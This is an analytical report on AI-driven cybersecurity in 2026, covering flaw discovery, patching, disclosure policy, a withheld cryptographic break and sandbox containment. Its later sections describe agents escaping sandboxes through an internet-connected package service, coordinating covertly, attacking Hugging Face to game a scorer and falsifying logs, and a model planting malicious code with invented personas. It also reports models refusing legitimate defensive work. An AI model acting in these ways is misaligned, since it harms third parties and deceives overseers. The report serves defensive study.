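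Defenders spend much of the time checking reports. By October Anthropic had more than 29,000 candidate flaws and had reviewed about 6,000 by hand, according to its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Maintainers then have to judge how serious each flaw is. Garrity found that, among findings rated by both Claude and a maintainer, Claude rated 91.5 percent high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent. A maintainer who trusted Claude's ratings would have almost no way to decide what to fix first. In 18 cases, someone had patched the flaw before Anthropic reported it.

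Anthropic's new service, OSS Scanner, offers projects free scans by its strongest models. VulnCheck objects that the service leaves more of the checking to maintainers. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg found that 41 of its 45 reports about curl described real but trivial problems that no user had run into. Eleven reports were still open when he wrote, and he was considering whether to leave the service. Accurate reports can therefore still waste a maintainer's time, and most open-source projects have less active teams than curl's.

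Organisations that repair their own code do much better than open-source projects. Customers of Claude Security used a publicly available model, Opus 4.7, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic's explanation is that these companies were fixing their own software, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers who receive reports from outside. Anthropic also says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Those issues may be much less serious than the open-source flaws, but the contrast suggests that a defender's staff and control over the code affect repair time at least as much as access to the best model.

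### Installing the patches

A patch protects a hospital only after the hospital installs it. There is much less public evidence on this step. Just Security describes a lag of "weeks to months" between the release of a patch and its installation, but gives no measured average. Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix, partly to protect people who are slow to update, even though Firefox is relatively easy to update. A hospital that has to test a patch on its medical equipment may take longer.

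Attackers also study published patches, and *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports Google's finding that hackers use language models to do this. When a supplier publishes a patch, the danger can therefore rise for a hospital that hasn't installed it.

Organisations have responded by patching faster, and some have broken their own systems. The clearest case is an outage on November 17, 2026, when the US National Security Agency lost an internal network for classified information during what it called scheduled routine maintenance. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said organisations had been patching flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, and that some systems did "not come back up". AI had helped find those flaws.

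The evidence about other outages that month is weaker. In *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*, Stanciuc (2026) cites a Washington Sun report that Wall Street executives and the NSA told members of Congress that hurried fixes for AI-found flaws had caused the outages. The report was based on three unnamed people. Publicly, JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug for its banking delays. Microsoft traced its email outage partly to a defect in a network fix that it had begun installing in the summer, and said that AI was not the cause. The administration saw no sign that the outages were connected.

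Still, the load on the people who install patches has grown. Microsoft's monthly update fixed about 1,400 flaws in October, compared with about 170 a year earlier. Suppose one fix in 1,000 causes a serious failure and a customer needs every fix. The chance of at least one failure would then rise from 16 percent with 170 fixes to 75 percent with 1,400. Few customers use all of Microsoft's products, so a hospital's actual risk would be lower, but a sensible administrator might still delay an update to avoid such a failure.

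In *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026), former security officials similarly warn that pressure to repair flaws quickly raises the risk of downtime if staff aren't careful. Cutting the average repair time from nine months to three therefore helps the hospital only if it still has time to test the patches, because an outage in an emergency department can harm patients just as a cyberattack can.

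### Defenders who are left out or refused

In the model, d is the share of systems whose defenders take part. Early membership of the access programmes was narrow. Just Security raised concerns about schools, hospitals and utilities, in the United States and abroad, that could not afford strong defences or had old equipment for which no patches exist. European governments asked why a private American company was making decisions that affected their national security. The US administration reportedly opposed a plan to add 70 organisations to Project Glasswing.

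Anthropic's later expansions reached more than 15 countries and opened applications to many more organisations. Counting members also understates participation, because hospitals benefit when their suppliers take part. But hospitals don't get this benefit for old equipment whose supplier has gone out of business.

Models can still refuse requests from approved defenders. In August OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards "can also block legitimate defensive work". Its specialist model at the time, GPT-5.5-Cyber, completed only 57.3 percent of requests for advanced security work, even though OpenAI had vetted its users. The replacement completed 95 percent. One early customer, the security company SpecterOps, said that the new model had finished in under a day some work that earlier models had not resolved in weeks. This testimonial comes from OpenAI's own announcement, but it suggests that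 professionals had lost a good deal of time to refusals.

The defensive tier still refuses some requests by design. OpenAI built a test with tasks based on vulnerabilities in GitLab, PostgreSQL and Jenkins, which many companies use to build software and store data. According to InternetUA's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Cyber* (2026), GPT-6 Cyber completed 95 percent of the tasks, while GPT-6 Astra with Daybreak Blue access refused all of them. To prove that such a flaw was dangerous in its own system, a hospital would need the offensive tier or an outside tester.

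### Hugging Face's responders

The most damaging refusals came in July 2026, when AI agents broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the record of the attack contained more than 17,000 events. The company's responders wanted AI models to rebuild the timeline from this record, list the stolen credentials, and separate real damage from decoys.

The responders first tried leading commercial models. Analysing the attack meant submitting large numbers of real attack commands and pieces of exploit code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The responders then switched to GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model, which they ran on their own machines, and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. This also kept the attackers' data, and the credentials in it, inside the company.

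The agents were OpenAI's, though Hugging Face did not yet know this, and OpenAI was running them with reduced refusals for its test. The attacking models therefore had fewer restrictions on writing attack code than the responders' models had on reading it.

That contrast is weak evidence against restricting access in general, because the refusals came from safeguards on general commercial services, and a vetted account might have avoided them. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised defenders to choose a capable model they can run themselves and test it before they need it. The case shows that open-weight models, which help attackers escape monitoring, can also help defenders in an emergency.

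Diana Kelley, security chief at Noma Security, went further in SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*, saying that no leading developer offered incident responders a verified way round the safeguards. This was slightly overstated, since OpenAI and Anthropic both had programmes for vetted security professionals by then. But an application process does little for a company that discovers a break-in before it has joined. Even Anthropic's later two-day target for its defensive tier would be too slow for an analysis that Hugging Face completed in hours.

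The programmes had other gaps. According to PromptArmor, a security company, Anthropic's verification programme in July did not cover Fable 5, and some approved teams still ran into blocks on the models it did cover. Many organisations also could not accept Fable 5's data retention and human review, because records of a break-in can contain passwords and customers' or patients' data.

Hugging Face had engineers who could set up a large model quickly and machines to run it on, but most hospitals have neither. A realistic way for them to follow the company's advice is probably to arrange in advance for an outside firm to do the analysis, and to ask which model that firm would use if a commercial provider refused.

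### What the developers changed

OpenAI (2026) responded on July 21 by bringing Hugging Face into its access programme and encouraging other defenders to apply. In August it created Daybreak Blue, which explicitly covers incident response and should prevent many refusals like the ones Hugging Face met. Daybreak Blue doesn't help a company that hasn't applied or that can't send its data outside its own systems.

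Both developers have also moved money and staff towards repair. In June OpenAI started Patch the Planet with the security firm Trail of Bits to help open-source maintainers. It also sent Linux developers 304 critical findings from GPT-6 Cyber with proposed fixes, which saves the developers some work, though they still have to check that each fix is correct and breaks nothing else. Anthropic has partnered with Alpha-Omega, an open-source security project, to help maintainers sort through reports. Experts quoted in Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* still considered repair the main bottleneck when Anthropic merged its access programmes in October.

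In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI co-founder Brockman argues that businesses can make the internet more secure than ever if they act decisively.

Starting in January 2027, Anthropic plans to give maintainers 30 days to fix high- and critical-severity flaws before disclosing them, instead of the usual 90. If repairs take two months on average, maintainers will have fixed 78 percent of flaws after 90 days but only 39 percent after 30. The shorter deadline may persuade well-staffed companies to work faster. Volunteers who have already asked Anthropic to slow down will need more help. Without it, attackers will be able to read about many flaws before a patch exists.

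## Does it work to withhold discoveries?

Anthropic's 30-day deadline assumes that publishing a flaw eventually does more good than hiding it. Computer security specialists mostly agree, and say there is "no security through obscurity." Soldiers and spies say instead that "loose lips sink ships." The law professor Peter Swire tried to work out when each side is right. In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), he considers separately whether disclosure teaches attackers something and whether it helps defenders.

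| | Defenders gain little | Defenders gain a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers learn little | Publishing hardly matters | Publish, as open-source projects do |
| Attackers learn a lot | Keep it secret, like a convoy's route | Share it only with those who need it |

Publishing a flaw tells attackers less if they could have found it themselves. A burglar who trips a hidden alarm learns from it only once and probably gets arrested, but a hacker can buy a copy of a program, attack it at home thousands of times, learn something from each attempt and tell others. Swire therefore thinks that hiding flaws works badly for mass-market software. *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), on the Shostack + Friends Blog, explains that secrecy works better for surveillance, because a target learns little about an eavesdropper who stays hidden. Swire's model uses rankings of high and low rather than numbers, so two people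 can still disagree about how to classify a discovery.

### How disclosure deadlines work

Someone who finds a flaw can publish everything immediately, which is called full disclosure. This warns every user, but Hall and colleagues note that it may also give attackers a method before a patch exists. The usual compromise is coordinated disclosure, which delays publication until the supplier has had time to write a patch.

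The delay needs a deadline because a supplier that faces no publication date can leave a flaw unrepaired for years. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University normally allows 45 days before publication. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, allows 90. If the supplier produces a patch in time, Project Zero waits another 30 days so that users can install it. If attackers are already using the flaw, Project Zero gives the supplier only seven days. That exception fits Swire's model, because attackers who already know about a flaw learn little from its publication.

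In 2025 Project Zero also began announcing, about a week after it reports a flaw, which product is affected and when the deadline falls. It withholds the technical details, so there was already a precedent for telling the public that a weakness exists without explaining it.

These deadlines assume that somebody can write and deliver a repair within a few months. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe argued in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) that AI researchers should not take this for granted. They consider whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway, whether attackers could use it, how much effort defenders will put into a solution, whether a good solution exists, and how easily it can spread.

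Fixes for software flaws are fairly easy to spread, since one supplier can send the same patch to millions of machines. Fixes for other harms are harder to spread. If a researcher publishes a better way to imitate voices, a bank can stop identifying customers by voice, but there is no comparable fix for a grandfather who believes his grandson is on the phone. Shevlane and Dafoe concluded that the case for openness in software does not automatically apply to AI research, and that researchers have to make it again for each kind of discovery. They did not conclude that AI research should be secret.

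### The weaknesses of December 2026

Cryptography falls between these cases, because a repair exists but takes years to install. When a browser connects to a hospital's website for the first time, they must agree on a secret key while others may be listening. Many systems do this with elliptic curve cryptography. Each side picks its own secret number k and publishes a point on a curve, which it calculates by adding a fixed starting point to itself k times. This calculation is quick even when k is enormous, but working backwards from the point to k is extremely slow.

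The best general method in the public literature for breaking the common 256-bit elliptic curves takes about 2^128 steps. A machine that did a billion billion steps a second would need about 11 trillion years. If a mathematical shortcut reduced the work to 2^80 steps, the same machine would need two weeks.

Anthropic had already published some AI discoveries in cryptography. In July, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), Mythos Preview helped its researchers weaken HAWK, a newer scheme for digital signatures, and improve an attack on a cut-down version of the AES cipher. Neither result affected any system in use. On November 30 the company published a theoretical attack on some of the mathematics behind newer encryption. The attack would need an impossibly large quantum computer. In Swire's terms, attackers learned little they could use and other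 cryptographers gained a lot, so publishing was sensible.

Anthropic and OpenAI treated another discovery differently. On December 2, the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, announced that AI companies had privately disclosed weaknesses in cryptography now in use. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the agency's advice to operators of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. These newer algorithms use different mathematics, chosen to withstand quantum computers. That night, eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, urged everyone else to switch too.

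Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed the next day that the discovery was new and valid. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, would not name the algorithms. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (Martin, 2026) reports that Whitehouse saw "no immediate threat" and expected the problem to remain "the domain of national security", out of reach of ordinary criminals. The NCSC had learned of the discovery from the Americans through classified channels.

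In a joint statement on December 5, the two companies said that their researchers had "separately found" the weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had promptly told the US government (Anthropic, 2026). They did not name any algorithms, and they withheld the methods and exact dates of discovery. They said that the weaknesses do not affect the US post-quantum standards, and that both companies were moving their own systems to those standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than planned.

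### How long the secret lasted

The companies and the government were keeping two secrets, the name of the weakened algorithm and the method of attack. The name leaked almost at once. On the day of the NSA's announcement, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda compared its wording with the agency's standing recommendations. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026), he concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than previously thought, while larger curves and RSA, an older system, might be adequate for now. He also inferred that the attack runs on ordinary computers, because nobody had mentioned progress in quantum machines.

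Five days later *The New York Times* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the weakness was in elliptic curve cryptography. Slashdot's *Anthropic, OpenAI Found Flaw In Weaker Version of Elliptic Curve Cryptography* (2026) adds that, according to the newspaper, exploiting it does not require a quantum computer. The companies have not confirmed the report, but it fits Valsorda's reading well. A foreign intelligence service probably drew the same conclusions on December 2.

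Keeping the name secret was also of doubtful value, because defenders could use it. A company that can't switch to post-quantum algorithms this year would want to know whether a larger curve is a safe stopgap. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, had been briefed, but he publicly told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. Anyone who followed his warning would have had no reason to prefer one old algorithm to another.

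There is a stronger case for keeping the method secret. A hospital can replace the algorithm without knowing how an attack works, so publishing the method would help attackers much more than it would help most defenders. As of December 8, it does not appear to have leaked. But it may be harder to guard than a model, because a mathematical method might fit in an email, while the weights of a very large model can take up more than a terabyte.

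AI models found the shortcut, so keeping the original notes secret would achieve little if a customer could ask a model on general sale to find it again. Anthropic and OpenAI say they are strengthening the safeguards on their models, including those that only their own staff use, to stop them from helping with new attacks on widely used cryptography. Withholding this discovery therefore depends on restricting access to the models, and stolen accounts and jailbreaks have already exposed weaknesses in those restrictions.

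When a discovery is kept secret, outsiders have to take it on trust. In *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), published in July, the cryptographer Matthew Green explained how outsiders can check a published attack. If it recovers keys within hours, as the attack on a weakened version of HAWK did, its finders can release the code for anyone to run. Green says a result that only speeds up an attack is harder to check. A computer-checked proof can help, but experts still have to make sure that it proves the right statement. In December the public had neither code nor proof and had to rely on the word of two companies and two governments.

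The companies could have offered some evidence without revealing the method by asking an outsider to generate a public key and then announcing the matching secret number. But that works only if they have enough computing power to carry out the attack, and they may not. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the companies have not cracked encryption but think they plausibly could with enough computing power.

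### Will somebody else find it?

Keeping a flaw secret protects people only until someone else discovers it. Two laboratories apparently found this one within weeks of each other, which suggests that the method would be hard to keep secret for years.

How much this weakens the case for withholding depends on how independent the two discoveries were. *Anthropic and OpenAI findings on elliptic curve encryption alarm NSA* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026), which classes the story as rumour, says *The New York Times* reported that Anthropic made the discovery in October and OpenAI largely reproduced it in November. If OpenAI knew nothing of Anthropic's work, the result was within reach of any laboratory with a strong enough model. If OpenAI had heard that there was something to find, the discoveries were less independent, but a hint was enough to prompt a successful search, and everybody has had that hint since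 December 2. The companies could settle the question by publishing their dates, but they have declined to do so.

A calculation with invented numbers illustrates why the hint matters. Suppose three other groups could find the shortcut, each with an independent 5 percent chance of doing so in any month. The chance that at least one succeeds within six months is 1 − 0.95^18, or about 60 percent. If the announcement makes them look harder and doubles their monthly chance, the figure rises to about 85 percent. The real numbers could be much lower. Anthropic and OpenAI have some of the strongest models, so their success is little evidence of what a weaker laboratory can do.

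Open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones on hacking tests. Nobody has published a similar figure for cryptography research, and the models that found these weaknesses were not on sale. But if the lag is similar, outsiders could have comparable models well before most organisations have replaced their algorithms. Prince also expects more discoveries of this kind, and told Fortune that this one was only the start (Nolan, 2026, *‘This isn’t over’*).

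### What a few months of silence can protect

Patching ordinary software takes weeks or months, but replacing cryptography can take years because so many devices have to change together. Britain wants organisations to move their highest-priority systems to new cryptography by the end of 2030, and it kept that date after the discovery. Some equipment will never be moved, and the NSA warned that buyers may be unable to secure some devices on sale today, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*.

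With so much left to replace, even a short delay could prevent some attacks. How much it protects depends on what the cryptography is for. The mathematician Michele Mosca proposed a simple test for encrypted data. Let x be the number of years the data has to stay secret, y the number of years a switch to new encryption will take, and z the number of years until attackers can break the old kind. The owner is in trouble if

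x + y > z

Attackers can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it later, and the NSA says adversaries are already doing so. If a hospital's records have to stay private for 20 years and the hospital needs four years to switch to new encryption, the old encryption has to hold for 24 years. Keeping the method for breaking it secret for one more year hardly helps, because a spy who has recorded the traffic can read it a year later.

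A digital signature lets an infusion pump check that an update comes from its manufacturer, and an attacker who could forge a signature could install anything on the pump. But a forgery is useless once the pump stops accepting the old kind of signature, so for signatures x is close to zero, and the hospital needs the old algorithm to stay secure for only four years. If attackers would otherwise have found the shortcut after three and a half years, one more year of secrecy would prevent every forgery.

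Much of the recorded-traffic problem is already being solved. Whitehouse said that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70 percent of British internet traffic, and that people whose devices update automatically will get the rest without doing anything. Signatures have further to go, and Valsorda thinks the work on them can no longer wait. So keeping the method secret seems most useful where defenders have made the least progress, as with signatures.

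Silence before the announcement was less useful. If Anthropic made its discovery in October, most organisations spent the next month or two not knowing they had reason to hurry, and some presumably bought equipment they will never be able to secure. Only those who knew of the discovery could use that time to prepare. After the NSA's announcement, everyone could start replacing algorithms while the method stayed secret, which is much better for defenders. Officials could recommend new algorithms without revealing the method because those algorithms already existed. According to Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, the NSA also wants systems whose owners can swap one algorithm for another without rebuilding everything. That resembles Kerckhoffs's demand for a key that is easy to change, and it would shorten the next migration, whoever finds the next flaw.

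### The reported request to pause

The US government may have gone further than asking for secrecy. VandeHei reports that officials asked the companies to pause this line of research, partly because they feared China would steal it, and that it is unclear whether all of them did. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) says the NSA disputed such reports on December 8. Outsiders cannot tell whether any laboratory stopped work, or for how long.

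Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for laying the theoretical foundations of modern cryptography, argues against such a pause (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She supports careful disclosure, especially when defenders need time, but distinguishes it from slowing discovery itself. She argues that cryptography became reliable through decades of open attack and review, and that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Anthropic and OpenAI cite her in their statement. Goldwasser and the laboratories all have a stake in the question, because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products and they want to continue their research.

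Her argument is strongest if rivals are close behind, because a pause would then leave American defenders unaware of weaknesses that someone else is about to find. If rivals are a year or two behind, a pause could postpone the first discovery anywhere. Defenders would then have more time to replace old algorithms, but less reason to do it. The NSA had been recommending post-quantum cryptography for years, and Whitehouse complained that some organisations still treated the deadlines as optional. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own migration forward by several years only in response to an actual discovery, which suggests that a pause would have hurt defenders more by reducing their urgency than it helped them by giving them time.

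### Biology, where nobody can ship a patch

Secrecy in cryptography is needed only until the last old algorithm is replaced, but a recipe for a dangerous virus has to stay secret indefinitely because nobody can replace the human immune system. A vaccine is the closest equivalent to a patch. The fastest in history took about 11 months, from the publication of the coronavirus genome in January 2020 to the first British approval that December, and health services then had to inject it into people one at a time. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, a solution may exist, but it spreads slowly and arrives after the harm has begun.

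Keeping biological discoveries secret is difficult too. In December 2011 a US advisory board asked two journals to leave out key details of experiments that had made bird flu spread between ferrets. The following March the board accepted revised versions, and both papers appeared within months. But the sceptics' best alternative to restricting AI models, making targets harder to damage, is much weaker in biology than in computing. Suppliers of synthetic DNA can check what customers order, and governments can stockpile treatments, but a hospital can't isolate its patients from the air. Security against biological attacks therefore depends more on restriction, and a developer can reasonably restrict help with biology on weaker evidence of danger than it would need to restrict help with hacking.

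The best experiment so far found little danger from the models of its time. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. About half could use AI models and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet. The participants then tried tasks in a real laboratory that together resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic code. Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the core set of tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent).

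In the summer of 2025, AI did not make beginners competent at virology lab work. Growing cells and handling tiny volumes of liquid take practice, and advice on a screen doesn't replace it. But so few people finished that the trial would have needed more than 400 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting even a doubling of the completion rate, from 5 to 10 percent. Results on the separate tasks also hinted at a benefit. In cell culture, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The pooled estimate across tasks was that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

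The trial is a weak guide to the models of December 2026, which are far more capable than those the participants used. It also tested beginners, so it doesn't measure how much a model could help a trained biologist, who already has the manual skills and may lack only a plan. A new trial with current models would be much more informative, but it would take months, and developers would probably have released stronger models before the results were available.

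## Do isolation and auditing hold up when tested?

Sceptics of restricted access would rather rely on isolating computers than on vetting the users of AI models. A hospital can isolate its computers, for example, though it can't isolate its patients from a virus. Isolation should be judged the same way as the restrictions, by how well it works against an opponent trying to defeat it. The hardest public test so far happened by accident in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI thought it had isolated broke into Hugging Face.

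### What OpenAI's agents did

OpenAI was using ExploitGym to measure how well its models could write exploits. It switched off some of its usual safeguards to see the models' full ability, and ran the agents in sandboxes without direct internet access. To pass a task, an agent had to retrieve hidden data, called a flag, from the program it was attacking. An unreleased research model was responsible for most of the activity that followed. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the outside investigators, attributes roughly 5 percent of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol.

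Those investigators came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory. METR's full report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 1,200 agents that should have been working alone had set up a message board and sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, although they often recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task.

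METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked so they could fool it, though news reports mostly described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers. The agents could already generate the flag for any task, using a method they had worked out within hours of setting up the board, but they expected the scoring program to check how they had got it. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

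OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives more weight to the agents' search for solutions online, but agrees that the scoring program kept many of them going. It also identifies the tasks as a cause. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. Some of the 198 were probably impossible, and the agents rarely gave up.

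Between July 11 and 13, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They then turned to OpenAI's own network, and by July 19 they had administrator access to one of its research clusters. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI took about a week to realise that its agents had broken into another company. On July 17, the day after Hugging Face announced the break-in, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected.

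### Was the idea at fault, or the environment?

Agents this capable may be able to escape from any sandbox engineers can build. If so, isolation is no more dependable than an identity check. But OpenAI's environment may have lacked things that isolation requires, and a better one might have contained the agents.

Much of OpenAI's technical report suggests that the environment was at fault. OpenAI's network controls blocked at least one agent's attempt to connect directly to the internet. But the agents could reach an internal service that supplied software packages and had its own internet connection. They bypassed the controls by exploiting flaws in that service. Anderson had warned in 1972 that a checkpoint is useless against any program that can bypass it.

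| What isolation requires | What OpenAI had | What OpenAI changed |
|---|---|---|
| Agents on separate tasks can't communicate | A shared service where any agent could leave messages | Removed the service from this environment |
| No indirect route to the internet | A shared service with its own connection | Banned direct and indirect connections for high-risk work |
| Each run has its own narrow permissions | One login that many runs shared | Withdrew the shared login from new runs in early July |
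| Staff stop a run that may have broken out | An alarm on June 27 that did not lead to a stop | Told staff to pause a run if they can't rule out danger within 30 minutes |

OpenAI withdrew the shared login a few days before the agents broke into Hugging Face, so fixing that weakness alone was not enough.

People also made mistakes. A team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and the internet in late May. On June 27, staff traced an alarm to the ExploitGym test, but the staff on call advised that the test did not have to stop. On July 5, responders found that somebody had taken control of the shared service. They took it offline and later rebuilt it, and testing resumed on July 7. The agents were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI says the leaders handling the July 5 incident did not understand why the message board mattered. The company's monitoring had produced useful records,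 but nobody with the authority to end the test put them together.

This account is fairly favorable to isolation and should be read with caution. It comes from OpenAI, which would prefer its mistakes to be fixable. The agents also found several previously unknown flaws, and two of the agents took control of the virtual machine around their sandbox. If supporters of isolation can blame every escape on a missing property, no escape could count against their view.

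A fair test would specify the required properties in advance. Engineers would build an environment with all of them, and independent testers would give equally capable agents impossible tasks inside it. If the agents still escaped, isolation would be at fault, at least as engineers can build it today. If they escaped only after the testers removed a property, such as the ban on indirect connections, that would be good evidence that OpenAI's environment was to blame. According to its list of work, AISI published a benchmark for sandbox escapes in March 2026, which could supply part of such a test.

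The test would have to be large. If no agent escapes in 1,000 independent runs, the testers can be 95 percent confident only that the escape rate is below about 0.3 percent. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and at a 0.3 percent escape rate, 20,000 agents would produce 60 escapes.

Keeping agents from communicating with each other also matters. If each of 20,000 agents has a one in 10,000 chance of finding a way out, two will find one on average. If the agents share a message board, all 20,000 can get out instead of just those two. In July, hundreds of agents took only hours to copy one agent's method of attacking Hugging Face.

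In two other incidents that summer, the boundaries were already open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models reached the internet during tests and got into the systems of three organisations. The company found these cases by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) traces the internet access to a misconfiguration in another company's test environment.

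The other incident happened at AISI, which had deliberately given its agents internet access so they could download tools. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. No agent tried to break out of the sandbox, so the incident is evidence of the danger of an open connection but provides little evidence about how strong the sandbox was.

### Defences that slowed the models

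AISI's incident is more informative about which defences work. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions. In the worst case, it tried to covertly add malicious code to a public software project, and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the maintainer refused. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in an isolated environment, where it could do no harm. AISI's general network monitoring then flagged unusual traffic leaving a test machine, and staff ended every run within an hour.

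These are ordinary precautions, and they worked against one of the strongest hacking models in the world. But the activity went on for about three days before the alarm was raised. AISI concedes that in several cases the precautions only narrowly worked and relied on alert people, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

Hugging Face also noticed the intrusion sooner than OpenAI did. It says an AI system that sorts its security alerts detected the intrusion by connecting several signals. The company cut off the attackers on July 13, two days after they got into its servers. OpenAI, which was running the agents, stopped them about a week later. This is encouraging for defenders, because Hugging Face had to rely on its own records, while OpenAI could have read the agents' reasoning.

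The agents also benefited from lapses that have little to do with AI. They first got into Hugging Face with 14 working credentials they found in public, and one of their last steps in OpenAI's network used a recent flaw that was already public. Cancelling exposed credentials and patching promptly would have blocked both routes, but not the attacks that relied on unknown flaws. A company needs narrow permissions and barriers between its systems to defend against those.

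OpenAI has since tested how much its normal safeguards would have helped. With the instructions and surrounding software that its customers get, the models' tendency to attack outside systems fell more than 100-fold in some tests. That drop depends partly on the instructions, which an agent can disregard. The company also says its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. However, OpenAI improved that monitoring after studying this incident, so it may do worse against a new kind of misbehaviour. AISI reported in September that GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks on software supply chains in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

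Official tests provide little evidence about which defences a hospital should buy. When AISI tested Mythos Preview in the spring, it concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had a way in. It could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. In July, AISI's test ranges still had no penalty for setting off alerts. AISI would help defenders more if it ran the same attack on the same network several times, changing one defence each time. A hospital could then compare, for example, the benefit of network segmentation with that of a night-time security team.

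Defenders can also use models to look for weak configurations before an attacker does. AISI let several leading models search a test copy of its research platform for two weeks, and it found and fixed several real problems. The shared service and shared login at OpenAI were broadly similar problems.

National cyber agencies have mostly responded to the new models by repeating old advice with more urgency. On June 22, 2026, Britain's NCSC and its partners in the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, named five priorities. ramsac's *The AI shift in cyber risk*, a summary by a British IT company, lists them:

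- expose fewer systems to attack
- patch faster
- retire old systems
- strengthen identity and access controls
- rehearse the response to an incident

None of these depends on who can use Mythos. New Zealand's NCSC, in *Frontier AI* (2026), likewise calls effective security controls the best line of defence and tells organisations to prepare to detect and contain intruders. The Australian Signals Directorate goes furthest, saying it is "no longer safe" to assume attackers are many months behind the leading models, according to iTnews' *UK cyber security agency warns of AI-driven 'patch wave'*. The agencies agree with the sceptics about what a hospital should do, but their advice is also compatible with restricting the models.

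### Who gets to see the records

OpenAI had detailed records of its agents' work throughout the incident, but outsiders could see them only if OpenAI invited them to. This arrangement lets outsiders check less than they could if they had a right to see the records.

METR and Redwood still got a lot from OpenAI's invitation. OpenAI gave their investigators about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning, although many were missing a small part of the activity. It also gave them free use of its models, which METR valued at about $400,000. The three investigators had planned to work at OpenAI for two days but worked there for six in total, as OpenAI asked them back twice after they raised questions about the data. Their finding about the agents' motive matters for prevention, because hiding the answers better would not have removed the main reason for the attack.

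Many agents also tried to falsify the logs, which showed the investigators how well the logs held up. In at least 96 transcripts, an agent made it look as though a command had produced a result that it had not. All the cases METR found were small experiments. Agents also tried to erase earlier actions, but METR saw no sign that they had altered OpenAI's main record by July 13. Some edited copies they could reach while reasoning that these were not the copies that counted.

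Keeping the main record out of the agents' reach therefore seems to have worked, though the record still included their false entries. METR can't rule out that it missed cleverer fakes, especially because it had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable.

The outside investigation was limited to seven questions that OpenAI had agreed to. They did not cover how well its safeguards had worked, how far the agents had got into its systems, or whether its repairs were adequate, so the report can't settle whether isolation is flawed in principle. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to check the technical side of its key findings, which makes that check less independent than an inspector's would be.

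OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where noted. METR also admits that some of its drafting decisions were affected by worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future. Commenters beneath *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong were harsher. One said that nobody should call the report independent and asked for the kind of access that American air-crash investigators have.

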